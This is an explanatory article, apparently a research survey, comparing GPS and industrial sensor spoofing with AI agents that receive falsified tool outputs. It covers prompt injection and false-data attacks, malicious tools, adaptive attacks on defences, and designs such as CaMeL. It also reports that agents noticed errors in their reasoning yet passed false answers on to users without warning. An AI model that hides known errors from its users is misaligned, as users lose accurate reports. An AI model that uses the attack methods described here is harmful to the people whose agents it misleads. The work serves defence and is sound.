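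Psiaki's detector alerted the yacht's crew to the attack, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How to Detect a GPS Spoof on a Superyacht*. The test used real forged signals at sea, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it was only one demonstration against a known team of attackers. Two antennas also measure only the angle between a signal's direction and the line joining them, so signals from different parts of the sky can occasionally look alike.

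An attacker could try to defeat the detector with several transmitters in different directions, but matching the satellites' directions around a moving ship would be much harder than operating a single transmitter from shore. Signals that bounce off the ship's structure can distort the phase, so the detector has to tolerate some disagreement.

A ship needs at least one extra antenna and a receiver that can compare the phases. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2016 that researchers and some manufacturers were developing spoofing detectors, and estimated that the equipment for an attack cost about 2,000 dollars. Many ships still accepted false positions at airports in 2026, which suggests that effective detectors are not yet common on merchant vessels. Even with an alert, the crew has no trustworthy GPS position and needs another way to determine the ship's location.

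### Instruments the attacker cannot reach

Inertial sensors measure a vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, so a false radio signal does not affect them. However, small measurement errors quickly grow into large position errors. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, becomes a position error of 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Inertial sensors can therefore expose a sudden false jump in position, but a gradual false change may look like the sensors' own drift, which is smaller in better, more expensive sensors.

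GPS World describes a test on road vehicles that detects spoofing by comparing satellite signals with inertial measurements. The two disagreed much more in the densest parts of a city than in more open streets, because tall buildings block and reflect the genuine signals. The threshold can be set at the largest disagreement in a recording without spoofing. This gives no false alarms on that recording, but a longer drive may produce a larger disagreement and trigger one. The high threshold for dense streets also gives an attacker more room to spoof signals without being detected.

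False GPS data can still corrupt the inertial estimate if the navigation system blends the two, as happened with the helicopter's altimeter. The system can avoid this by keeping a second inertial estimate that it does not correct with GPS, but that estimate becomes less accurate over time.

Radar gives a ship another independent measurement of its position, because a GPS spoofer cannot alter radar echoes. Ships already carry radar, so checking it against GPS takes little more than the crew's attention, but the check works only near land or buoys.

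The simplest independent instrument in a plant may be a mechanical pressure gauge. Gas pressure bends a metal tube, which turns a needle, and there is no data connection for a remote attacker to use. A gauge helps only if somebody reads it, so its protection is slow and occasional. Plants also use pressure switches wired directly to a shutdown relay, which can act in a fraction of a second without the controller.

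A spring-loaded relief valve works without a sensor reading. If the spring is set to 12 bar, gas above that pressure pushes the valve open, whatever the controller reports. Such valves are standard on pressure vessels, but the exhaust valves at Natanz depended on an electronic controller and its sensor.

These devices can still fail together with the main sensor. If the gauge and the electronic sensor share a pipe, a blockage in it would affect both, and someone with physical access can tamper with either. A relief valve also doesn't stop an attack that keeps the pressure below 12 bar but slowly ruins the product.

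Independent routes can also be electronic. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) studies attackers who disturb a plant and remove the effects from its sensor readings. Under certain conditions, one secure command channel and two secure sensor channels can be enough to prevent such attacks, even if the attackers know the coding scheme's parameters. A plant may therefore gain more from protecting a few well-chosen connections than from adding many sensors to a network the attacker already controls.

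### What to do after an alarm

Detection is useful only if there is a suitable response, and an automatic shutdown is not always suitable. With the 0.03 bar watermark, the tank's detector gives about four false alarms a day. If each one stopped the plant, the detector would probably cause more trouble than the attacks.

Requiring repeated alarms reduces accidental shutdowns. If the tank shuts down only after three alarms in a row, each from a separate 100-second period, the chance of three false alarms is 0.005³. That is one accidental shutdown in about 25 years, provided the noise is independent and behaves as the model assumes. The rule still catches about 80 percent of replays in the first three full periods. However, the pressure can rise during those five minutes, so the rule suits only a tank that can safely wait that long.

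Parameshwaran and colleagues use a similar rule for their robot arm. When the detector's confidence that there is an attack stays above a limit for several checks in a row, a supervisor takes control away from the camera-based program. It measures the current speed with trusted sensors in the arm, then reduces the target speed by a fixed share at each step. At 10 percent per step, the target speed falls below a tenth of its original value after 22 steps. The stopping program needs no camera images, so the attacker cannot mislead it with the same recording.

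Requiring repeated evidence before sounding an alarm does not protect against an attacker who wants the alarm to sound. An attacker can replay old readings for five minutes, without touching the tank, just to make it shut down. Jamming a ship's GPS may have the same purpose. Frequent alarms can also lead operators to switch off the detector, which makes a later attack easier.

The response must therefore be one that the operator can tolerate even if an attacker triggers it repeatedly. Closing the tank's inlet for a few minutes while someone reads the mechanical gauge may cause little disruption. A ship's crew can disconnect the autopilot from GPS, slow down and fix the ship's position by radar. A car on a motorway may be safer keeping its lane by camera and leaving at the next exit than stopping at once. A power grid has no equivalent of stopping, so its operators might hold the last generator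 settings they could confirm and telephone the substations.

The severity of the response should then depend on the independent measurement. If the gauge shows 14 bar while the screen shows 10, the case for an immediate shutdown is strong. If the gauge matches the screen, the plant can keep running at reduced pressure while engineers look for the cause of the alarm. Where no independent measurement exists, the decision depends on which mistake would do more harm, which designers need to settle before an attack begins.

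An alarm may stop because the attacker has stopped transmitting, or because the false readings now match the model's false estimate. Before the system uses the sensor again, operators should reset that estimate using a source the attacker could not reach. Aftabi and colleagues leave automated recovery after an alarm to future work.

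## What AI agents do when a tool returns false results

An AI agent depends on its tools much as a controller depends on its sensors. The agent is a language model that works toward a goal in steps by calling tools and reading their output. A tool can be a web search, a program, a database or another model. In 2026, four groups of researchers falsified tool outputs or simulated malicious tools and measured the effect. Agents often repeated the false results, even when the same model answered correctly without a tool.

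### Tool outputs as sensor readings

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a replacement pump from the cheapest supplier. The model writes a search query, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model may then search again, compare prices with a calculator and place the order. The agent is running the same loop of measuring and acting that controls the gas tank. If a search result contains a false price, the agent orders from the wrong supplier, just as a controller with a false reading opens the wrong valve.

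The tank's engineers can set an alarm limit because they have a model of the tank and know how noisy its sensor is. An agent usually has neither. The closest thing it has to a prediction is what its language model learned in training. Nobody knows how much true search results normally differ from that, so nobody can calculate how many true results a given limit would reject. Tools are also most useful for looking up things the model has not learned, and its predictions about those are the weakest. If a tool returns a surprising price, the price may be false, or the supplier may have changed it last week.

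### Injected instructions and false data

An adversary who controls a tool's output can put instructions or false data in it. Hiding instructions in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection. For example, a supplier's web page might contain hidden instructions to send the user's card details somewhere else. A page with false data might instead list a pump at half its real price, so that the agent chooses that supplier while doing exactly what the user asked.

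A filter that looks for commands in tool outputs won't flag a wrong price, and an agent trained to obey only its user will still act on it. A developer's figure for how often a model resists prompt injection therefore doesn't show how often the model would repeat a false result. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. Their attacks contain no commands, only false evidence that the agent accepts without being told to.

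Many people can give an agent false evidence. Whoever writes a web page controls its content and can try to raise its search ranking. Anyone who can add documents to a shared knowledge base can mislead the agents that search it. The supplier of an online tool can return any result, because the tool runs on the supplier's computers. Another agent can also pass on a falsehood, either because an adversary controls it or because it has read a false page.

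Zhan and colleagues consider an adversary who can change what tools return but cannot see the agent's instructions or the inside of the model. They rate this adversary's opportunity as highest for knowledge bases that accept user contributions and for outside tools that agents choose by their descriptions, since an adversary can write an attractive description. They rate it as moderate for web search and lower for agents confined to a fixed set of tools.

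### A few false passages among ten

Zhan and colleagues placed a program between agents and their tools to alter the results before the agents received them. Their main experiments included about 11,000 runs and used five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In one set of tests, the agents judged whether factual claims were true or false, and could decline to answer. Each search returned ten passages, some of which another language model had written to support the wrong verdict.

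| False passages among the ten | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| One | 40.2% |
| Three | 55.8% |
| Five | 57.9% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the agent declined to answer. The claims were evenly split between true and false, so random guessing would have been wrong about half the time. Agents given three false passages were wrong slightly more often than that.

One false sensor among ten would barely change the median reading, but one false passage raised the agents' error rate fivefold. The comparison is imperfect because ten search results are not ten measurements of the same thing. Several may not address the claim at all, and a false passage written to settle it may be the only one that does, so an adversary can mislead an agent without controlling most of the results.

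The wording of the false passages also mattered. In a separate test, text in the neutral tone of a news agency led to wrong verdicts 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for a formal style with citations and statistics and 36.9 percent for hedged rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models discount heavy-handed persuasion, though they did not test that explanation. As with the slow false drift at sea, an adversary does best with false data that looks ordinary.

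They also report that agents wrongly rejected true claims 14.5 percent of the time when the wording was hedged ("results suggest"), against 6.8 percent when it was confident ("results prove"). That would let an adversary discredit a true claim by making it sound tentative. But the evidence is thin. The percentages for individual models imply about 15 true claims per model in each wording, so the difference comes to five or six verdicts, and two of the five models showed no difference.

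### Citation loops

False data can also waste an agent's effort without changing its conclusions. Zhan and colleagues asked agents to review the literature on a topic using a stored copy of a real citation database. The researchers had added fake papers to the copy, and these papers cited one another in a loop. An agent that followed the citations circled through the fake papers until it had used up its ten allowed tool calls.

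GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 entered these loops in about 95 percent of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 75 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25 percent. Once inside, they spent between 44 and 73 percent of their lookups on fake papers. An attack can also have a low success rate simply because the agent barely uses its tools. Llama 3 entered a loop only 5.6 percent of the time, but it looked up a paper and followed a reference in just 8 of 450 runs, and it entered a loop in 7 of those 8.

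Fake papers that appeared to come from leading journals and conferences misled agents 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent for those with invented venues and obvious oddities. The researchers designed even the crude fakes to mislead, so this compares careful forgery with careless forgery, not with accidental error. The tests of factual claims also included no accidental errors for comparison.

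Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false claims and avoiding loops are separate abilities. Statistical models trained to predict success in one kind of attack did little better than chance on the other, which supports this conclusion. The language models' scores fit it less well, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and Qwen2.5 worst at both when Llama 3 is left out.

### Plausible errors and arbitrary ones

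*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest comparison between random and crafted errors. The researchers tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model that summarizes documents. They counted an agent as adopting an error if a tool returned the error and it then appeared in the agent's final answer.

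In the search tests, agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to replace the true answer with a false one. Some false answers were plausible, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. Others were correct answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. The rest were invented names or absurd numbers, such as the year 54543.

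The code tests used 300 arithmetic problems. Whenever the agent ran a program, the tool multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor between 1.01 and 2. For half the problems, it also reversed the sign.

| Error returned by the tool | Agents adopted it | Adopted it on questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
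| Search: answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Code: wrong size, correct sign | 56.3% | 50.9% |
| Code: wrong size, reversed sign | 14.7% | 15.5% |

The last column covers only questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading the altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that flew on an American rocket in 1949 but never reached orbit.

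A false result taken from the answer to another question resembles a random fault, such as a database returning the wrong record, because nobody chose it to fit the question. Agents adopted such answers about one time in eight, and adopted plausible false answers more than five times as often. The gap has the same cause as in the gas tank, where an adversary can keep every false reading within the alarm limit. Testing an agent only with garbled or mismatched results would make it look much safer than it is.

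Agents adopted false results more often when they were less able to predict the correct ones, which explains much of the remaining variation. They adopted 13 percent of wrong sums but 57 percent of wrong logarithms, which are harder to estimate without a calculator. They adopted plausible search errors 60 percent of the time for facts that never change and 77 percent for facts that change quickly. There doesn't appear to be a sharp threshold at which agents start rejecting false results. When Yang and colleagues made the arithmetic errors much larger, with factors from about 2 to 101, agents still adopted them in 24.5 percent of runs, compared with 35.5 percent for the smaller errors.

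The test with summaries did not include random errors for comparison. When the second model's summary contained a false central claim, agents passed it on 40.1 percent of the time. In a harder test, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts that they could not read themselves, and a false report on the text determined their answer 94.7 percent of the time. The agents had no other source to check the report against, so this figure is weak evidence about their judgment.

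The search tests also favoured the adversary, because the false answer replaced the true one throughout the results. An agent that searched again got the same false answer, just as a ship's second GPS unit receives the same forged signal as the first. In Zhan and colleagues' passage tests, at least half of the search results were genuine, which is closer to what someone could achieve by publishing a few web pages.

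The altered calculator, by contrast, was easy to expose because it multiplied every printed number by the same factor. An agent that printed the number 1 would have seen the factor. This test would resemble a physical watermark. But an adversary who expected it could return 1 correctly and falsify only the answers that mattered.

### Errors that agents noticed and still reported

Agents sometimes gave the false answer even though their written reasoning had identified the error. For the two Qwen models that show their reasoning in full, Yang and colleagues examined what the model wrote before its final answer in runs where the agent adopted a false calculation. The reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem in 88 percent of these runs for the smaller model and 96 percent for the larger. It contained the correct number in 73 percent and 64 percent, respectively.

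The two models rarely warned users about this. The smaller model gave a warning in none of its 355 runs and the larger in 12 of 173. Across all 14 models, 4.2 percent of final answers that contained a false search result or calculation included a warning. Excluding Meta's Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of its answers that contained a false search result, the figure was 1.5 percent.

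The share of runs that mention a conflict should be read with some caution because it includes remarks about formatting and rounding. The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but their developer releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the two groups are hard to compare. The correct numbers are harder to dismiss, because in most of these Qwen runs the model wrote the right answer and then reported the wrong one.

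Measurements inside three open models are consistent with this. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity just after the first calculation came back. It scored at least 0.993 at separating true outputs from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information about the falsification was therefore present before the agents repeated the false outputs. This doesn't prove that the models recognized an error, because the classifier could have relied on any consistent difference between the two sets of outputs.

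Agents seem to adopt false results partly because they defer to the tool, at least for arithmetic. Six models adopted a false calculation 40.2 percent of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 1.8 percent when the user's message stated the same number. But in the tool runs, the models were instructed to use the code tool, so a model that trusted its own arithmetic would have been going against its instructions. For search results, the source made little difference. Agents adopted 75.4 percent of false answers from the search tool and 77.4 percent when the user pasted them in.

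Telling agents to be careful helped a little. Instructing them to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of false results from 75.4 to 70.0 percent for search and from 40.2 to 30.4 percent for code. Instructing them to compare results with the model's own knowledge lowered adoption further for search, to 67.6 percent, but also lowered accuracy with true results from 94.2 to 90.9 percent, the usual trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Extra training on examples of resisting false results lowered adoption by at most five percentage points, but one version raised it by almost ten in one model.

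### When a false tool is worse than none

A tool that sometimes gives false results may still be worth having if the agent would do badly without it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* by running the same agent with the same instructions when the tool returned correct material, wrong material or no evidence.

| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Wrong results |
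|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Checking claims, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The first two rows show how closely the answer's wording matches the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two show the percentage of correct answers. In the first three rows, the wrong results were passages about something other than what the agent asked for. The faulty calculator's results were off by about 10 percent.

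In every case the agent did worse with wrong results than with none. A better search tool did not change this, although it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score with correct results to 54.9. On questions that need several facts, GPT-4o's score dropped the most. It could answer many of these questions from memory, but its score fell from 52.7 to 2.8 when the tool kept returning irrelevant text.

Zhang and colleagues also compared irrelevant passages with plausible ones about closely related subjects. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.7 with the irrelevant passages and 9.5 with the plausible ones, so the cruder error did more harm here. These scores measure how close the agent's answer came to the true one. Yang and colleagues instead counted how often the agent gave a particular false answer, which is why their search results seem to contradict these. An agent that keeps searching through useless text and never answers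 would score near zero in Zhang's test without accepting anything false.

Some of the low scores probably have that cause. Guessing among the possible verdicts would score much higher than 11 percent, which suggests that many of those runs ended with no usable verdict or a statement that the evidence was insufficient. If so, irrelevant results act more like jamming, and plausible falsehoods more like spoofing. An adversary can return almost anything to make the agent fail, but has to make a particular answer believable to get the agent to give it.

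The harm also depended on the false results continuing. When only the first search returned false results and later ones were correct, Qwen2.5-7B's score recovered to 39.1, well above its score without any results. A single genuine source later in the task can therefore undo much of the damage, provided the adversary does not control it too.

Zhang and colleagues tried a check that repeats each query and accepts the result only if the answers agree. It rejected nearly all the wrong results for Qwen2.5-7B, but the agent's answers improved only modestly because it then had to rely on what the model had learned in training. For Llama 3.1, the check made things worse. An agent that rejects a false result still needs another way to find the answer, just as a ship's crew that detects spoofing still needs another way to find its position. The check would also miss a tool that returns the same false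 result each time a query is repeated, as the altered calculator did.

### A tool that behaves normally until the last step

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that wait before they do harm, as Stuxnet did. Its benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, contains 1,970 cases. In each, an agent tries an unfamiliar tool three times and then proposes a final action, such as exporting a shared document. A malicious tool appears to work normally during the trials and does harm only if the final command contains a certain combination of settings. Harmless versions look the same from outside, but their final command includes a safeguard that the malicious version leaves out.

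The benchmark does not let an agent carry out the whole task freely. A judge, which may be a language model or a purpose-built safety filter, sees the trials and the proposed action and decides whether to execute or reject it. Yan and colleagues combine the two possible mistakes in one score:

score = max(0, 100 − 2 × malicious actions accepted − 1.5 × harmless actions rejected)

Both quantities are percentages. A judge that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that rejects everything.

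| Judge | Malicious actions accepted | Harmless actions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no special training | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| Search for suspicious keywords | 93.3% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Two existing safety filters | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Small model trained on the benchmark | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |

GPT-5.4 rejected 77.8 percent of malicious actions, but it also rejected 80.4 percent of harmless ones, so its decisions did not distinguish between the two.

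The trained model did much better because it received both a structured summary of the trials and the settings of the final command. A different small model rejected 89 percent of harmless actions when given only the command, 41 percent when given only the trials, and 19 percent when given both. On unfamiliar tools from other benchmarks, the method still accepted only 2.4 percent of malicious actions but rejected about a quarter of harmless ones.

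These results depend on the malicious tools showing some sign of trouble during the trials. In Yan and colleagues' worked example, both consistency checks report a mismatch before the final command. An adversary who knew about the trained model could build a tool that behaves perfectly until the end, and the researchers leave such adaptive attacks to future work. The benchmark also contains no tools that are merely broken, so it does not test whether a judge handles accidental faults better than deliberate ones.

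### Results for newer models

Zhan and colleagues repeated part of their work with five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When five of the ten passages were false, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.4 percent for the 2024 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 26.3 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worst, at 52.4 percent.

The newer models entered citation loops 72.7 percent of the time, the same as the average for the four 2024 models that regularly used their tools. They spent less time in the loops, however, wasting 36 percent of lookups on average. Each model faced only about 100 cases of each kind, so small differences between models mean little.

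Yang and colleagues tested the most recent large models in the four studies, using plausible false search results and 90 of their questions.

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Adopted it after answering correctly without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The figures in the middle column are uncertain by 10 to 13 points either way, which is too much to rank the models. All four figures are below the 68 percent average of the 14 mostly smaller models, but those models answered the full set of questions. Size and recency do not guarantee resistance, since Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model in the main group, adopted 41.1 percent.

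The last column gives more reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. The larger models started with the right answer but gave it up in more than a third of cases after reading search results that contradicted it. Yang and colleagues did not also give these models unrelated answers, so the test does not show whether the gap between random and crafted errors is narrower in larger models.

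## Protecting an agent whose tool outputs an adversary may control

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Pay the plumber's latest invoice if my balance covers it." An adversary could hide an instruction in the email that carries the invoice, change the account number on the invoice, or make the balance tool return a false figure. Researchers have made much more progress against hidden instructions than against false data.

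### Sceptical prompts and filters

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to doubt its tools. As the previous section described, agents adopted about 75 percent of false search results without this instruction and only slightly fewer with it. When Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to the search results, agents adopted 70.3 percent of false answers labelled "low" and 74.9 percent of those labelled "high". Telling agents to report conflicts to the user lowered adoption to 72 percent.

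Instructing the agent to make further tool calls when results conflict did not reduce accuracy when the results were true, so the instruction does little harm beyond taking more time. But the same adversary may also control the outputs of those calls. Reliability labels on tool results help only if someone else assigns them, and that person must already know which results are unreliable.

A filter is a separate model that screens what the agent reads or what it is about to do. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They used 935 attacks with injected instructions and 108 in which false data was disguised as trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. Without a filter, the agent, GPT-5.2, resisted almost all the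 injected instructions, but 49.1 percent of the false-data attacks succeeded.

The filter on incoming text caught 326 of the instruction attacks (35 percent) and none of the false-data attacks. The other filter, which compared the agent's planned actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks. In these attacks the agent was still doing the task the user had set. Paying the plumber, for example, looks like the right action even if the account number is false.

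### Why fixed attacks give misleading scores

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90 percent against most of them. Two defences that only emphasize the user's request had let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through more than 95 percent of the adapted ones.

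The fixed attacks were deliberate, but they were designed against earlier systems. Against a new defence they resemble random faults, because they were not adapted to evade it. A high score on them, like the gas tank's 97 percent detection rate for arbitrary sensor failures, is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an adversary who can choose the input.

An adversary can also keep trying. If each new variation has a 1 percent chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds. An adversary who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts.

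Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not measure how much effort each defence adds. A filter may still stop careless attackers. But to learn how it performs against a determined attacker, developers need a test in which the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it, like the one Urbina and colleagues used for industrial detectors.

### How CaMeL pays an invoice

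CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what untrusted data can influence rather than trying to recognize attacks. It divides the agent into two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. The planning model receives the user's request but never a tool's output, while the reading model processes tool outputs but cannot call tools. The interpreter carries out the plan.

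For the plumber's invoice, the planning model might write these steps as computer code:

1. Find the latest email from the plumber.
2. Have the reading model extract the amount due and the account number.
3. Ask the bank's tool for the balance.
4. If the balance is at least the amount due, pay that amount to that account. Otherwise, tell the user.

The planning model finishes the plan before the reading model opens the email. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the user's tax records may mislead the reading model, but that model can only return values for the amount and the account number, and no step in the plan forwards files. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe this guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the agent takes but cannot add a new one.

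The plan alone does not protect the account number, so CaMeL also tracks data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call. A bank policy could require that the account number for a payment come from the user or from a list of saved payees. The number from the invoice carries the email's label, so the interpreter blocks the payment. If the plumber is on the saved list, the plan can take the number from there, and a forged number in the email has no effect.

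The false balance is harder to stop. Suppose the account holds 200 dollars, the invoice is for 900, and a compromised balance tool returns 5,000. The condition in step 4 is met, so the agent pays the right plumber the right amount with money the user doesn't have. Every action was in the plan. The label correctly records that the figure came from the bank's tool, but it doesn't show that the figure is true, just as a valid signature on a reading doesn't show that the sensor wasn't tampered with.

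CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks which actions depend on a condition. If the policy treated the balance as untrusted, strict mode could block this payment, but it would then block every legitimate payment that depends on the same balance check.

### What the restrictions cost

In its original evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while task performance remained comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Later tests by other researchers found a much larger loss of performance when the policies were active. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks with two models. Without policies, CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks with one model and 71 percent with the other. With policies, it completed 37.5 percent with either. With so few tasks, each figure is uncertain by more than 20 points, but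 the drop was large for both models.

Choi and colleagues compared CaMeL's strict mode with lighter defences on tasks from all parts of AgentDojo.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Written limits on each action | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

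The random tags work somewhat like a physical watermark, because an adversary who cannot predict a tag cannot convincingly imitate the field that carries it. The tags failed when the adversary added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a forged transaction in a list it was adding up. The limits on actions failed when the rules allowed the false value.

CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, which is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 3 percent. Its normal mode let through 23.1 percent, partly because a programming error dropped a value's label when the reading model extracted the value from a tool's output.

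*SPA* (2026), another design with similar rules, shows that such rules may add little security on an easy test. Four of 949 attack runs succeeded without the rules and none did with them, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53 to 29 percent. The rules stopped about half of all runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a sensitive tool. Many ordinary tasks require this, including the plumber's invoice.

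CaMeL seems to reduce success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. It lowered success by 21.6 points on average across five models but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding policies would probably lower success further.

The researchers mainly studied groups of agents that delegate work to one another. An agent may copy text from a tool into its request to a second agent, which then treats the text as an instruction from its user. Injected instructions succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to zero when untrusted values went through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model could not read. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without these defenses, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the benchmark's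 particular attacks.

The design is least suited to agents that must observe before choosing an action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planning model must anticipate every screen, and the agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. A deceptive image could still steer the agent into a harmful branch of the plan. Policies do little to prevent this, because the same click can close a window on one screen and confirm a purchase on another.

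Two projects try to loosen the restrictions selectively. The agent built for *The LLMbda Calculus* allows a plan to specify in advance that a particular untrusted value may be treated as trusted. This is safest when the value has few possibilities. If the reading model can only sort an invoice into one of four categories, an adversary can at most make it choose the wrong one. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

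Both successful attacks came from a task in which the user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the adversary had replaced the file's contents. A rule based on where data came from can block all such payments or allow them all, but it cannot distinguish the forged file from the real one.

*Sightline* (2026) addresses a different cause of lost tasks: after a model reads one untrusted page, everything it produces inherits that page's label. The method estimates which inputs an output drew on and removes the labels that came from other inputs. In its AgentDojo test, almost all the attacks examined kept their labels. Because the estimate is a statistical test, an adversary could try to craft data that influence the output without the test detecting it.

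### When a second source counts

No label can show that a balance or a price is true, so the agent needs other evidence. A second source can help, but only if it is independent of the first. Suppose a true claim is three times as likely as a false one to appear in a careful news report. One report turns even odds into 3 to 1, and a second independent report turns them into 9 to 1. A copy of the first report leaves them at 3 to 1. A page that an adversary would have planted whether or not the claim was true does not change the odds at all.

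*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) expresses this as a condition for a worthless report:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the fact in question, R is the set of reports already accepted, and Z is the new report. The quantity I measures how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already knows R. The paper proves that the text of two identical reports cannot show whether one is a copy or both are independent, so an agent also needs to know how the reports were produced.

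Language models are poor at making this distinction. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people. Replacing one report with three identical reprints from different outlets raised acceptance from 6 to 71 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 21 to 90 percent for phi4, both small models. Adding a note that the reprints came from a single source barely changed this. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, but without it the model had accepted 64 percent based on one report.

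Removing the copies from the model's input worked better for the small models. Metales and colleagues used software to group reports that appeared to derive from one another and gave the model one report from each group. They tested this on about 15,000 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9 percent of those spread by plain copies, 14 percent of those spread by reworded copies, and 34 percent when the reworded copies also contained invented details. Grouping also lowered the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

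The rise from 9 to 34 percent shows that an adversary can evade the grouping by making copies look less alike. False reports written separately by people who coordinate are even harder to defend against, and the researchers call them an open problem.

Two searches that return copies of one planted page provide only one source, even if the search engines are different. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades agents using a judging model that traces each cited page to where its evidence originated. An agent passes only if it has at least two separate origins. This rule depends on pages disclosing their true origins, and a planted page can misrepresent its own.

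Asking a second agent can create the same false confidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents may provide much less than three independent opinions if they share a model family, a document collection or a tool. This is another case of common-mode failure. In the invoice example, a budgeting program that downloads its figures through the compromised balance tool would repeat the false 5,000 dollars. The bank's app on the user's phone would be an independent source unless the adversary also controlled the phone or the bank.

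### Signatures and test questions

A tool's supplier could sign every result so that nobody can alter it undetected on the way to the agent. But signatures would not have stopped the false-data attacks on AgentDojo, because the tools in that experiment worked correctly and would have put valid signatures on text that an adversary had written. Signing would still let investigators prove later which supplier sent a false result.

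An agent could also mix in questions whose answers it already knows. If a tool falsifies a share f of its answers and cannot recognize the test questions, n of them expose it with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tool falsifies one answer in ten at random, 20 test questions have an 88 percent chance of producing at least one wrong answer. The same questions will miss a tool that falsifies only the account balance, and only before a large payment, unless one of them covers that case.

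The evidence for test questions is indirect. The closest comes from Yan and colleagues, whose defence tries an unfamiliar tool three times and checks, among other things, that its answers are consistent. It began to distinguish malicious tools from harmless ones only after the third trial. Each trial takes time, and a tool that behaves perfectly until the trials end would probably still pass.

### Confirmation and limits on costly actions

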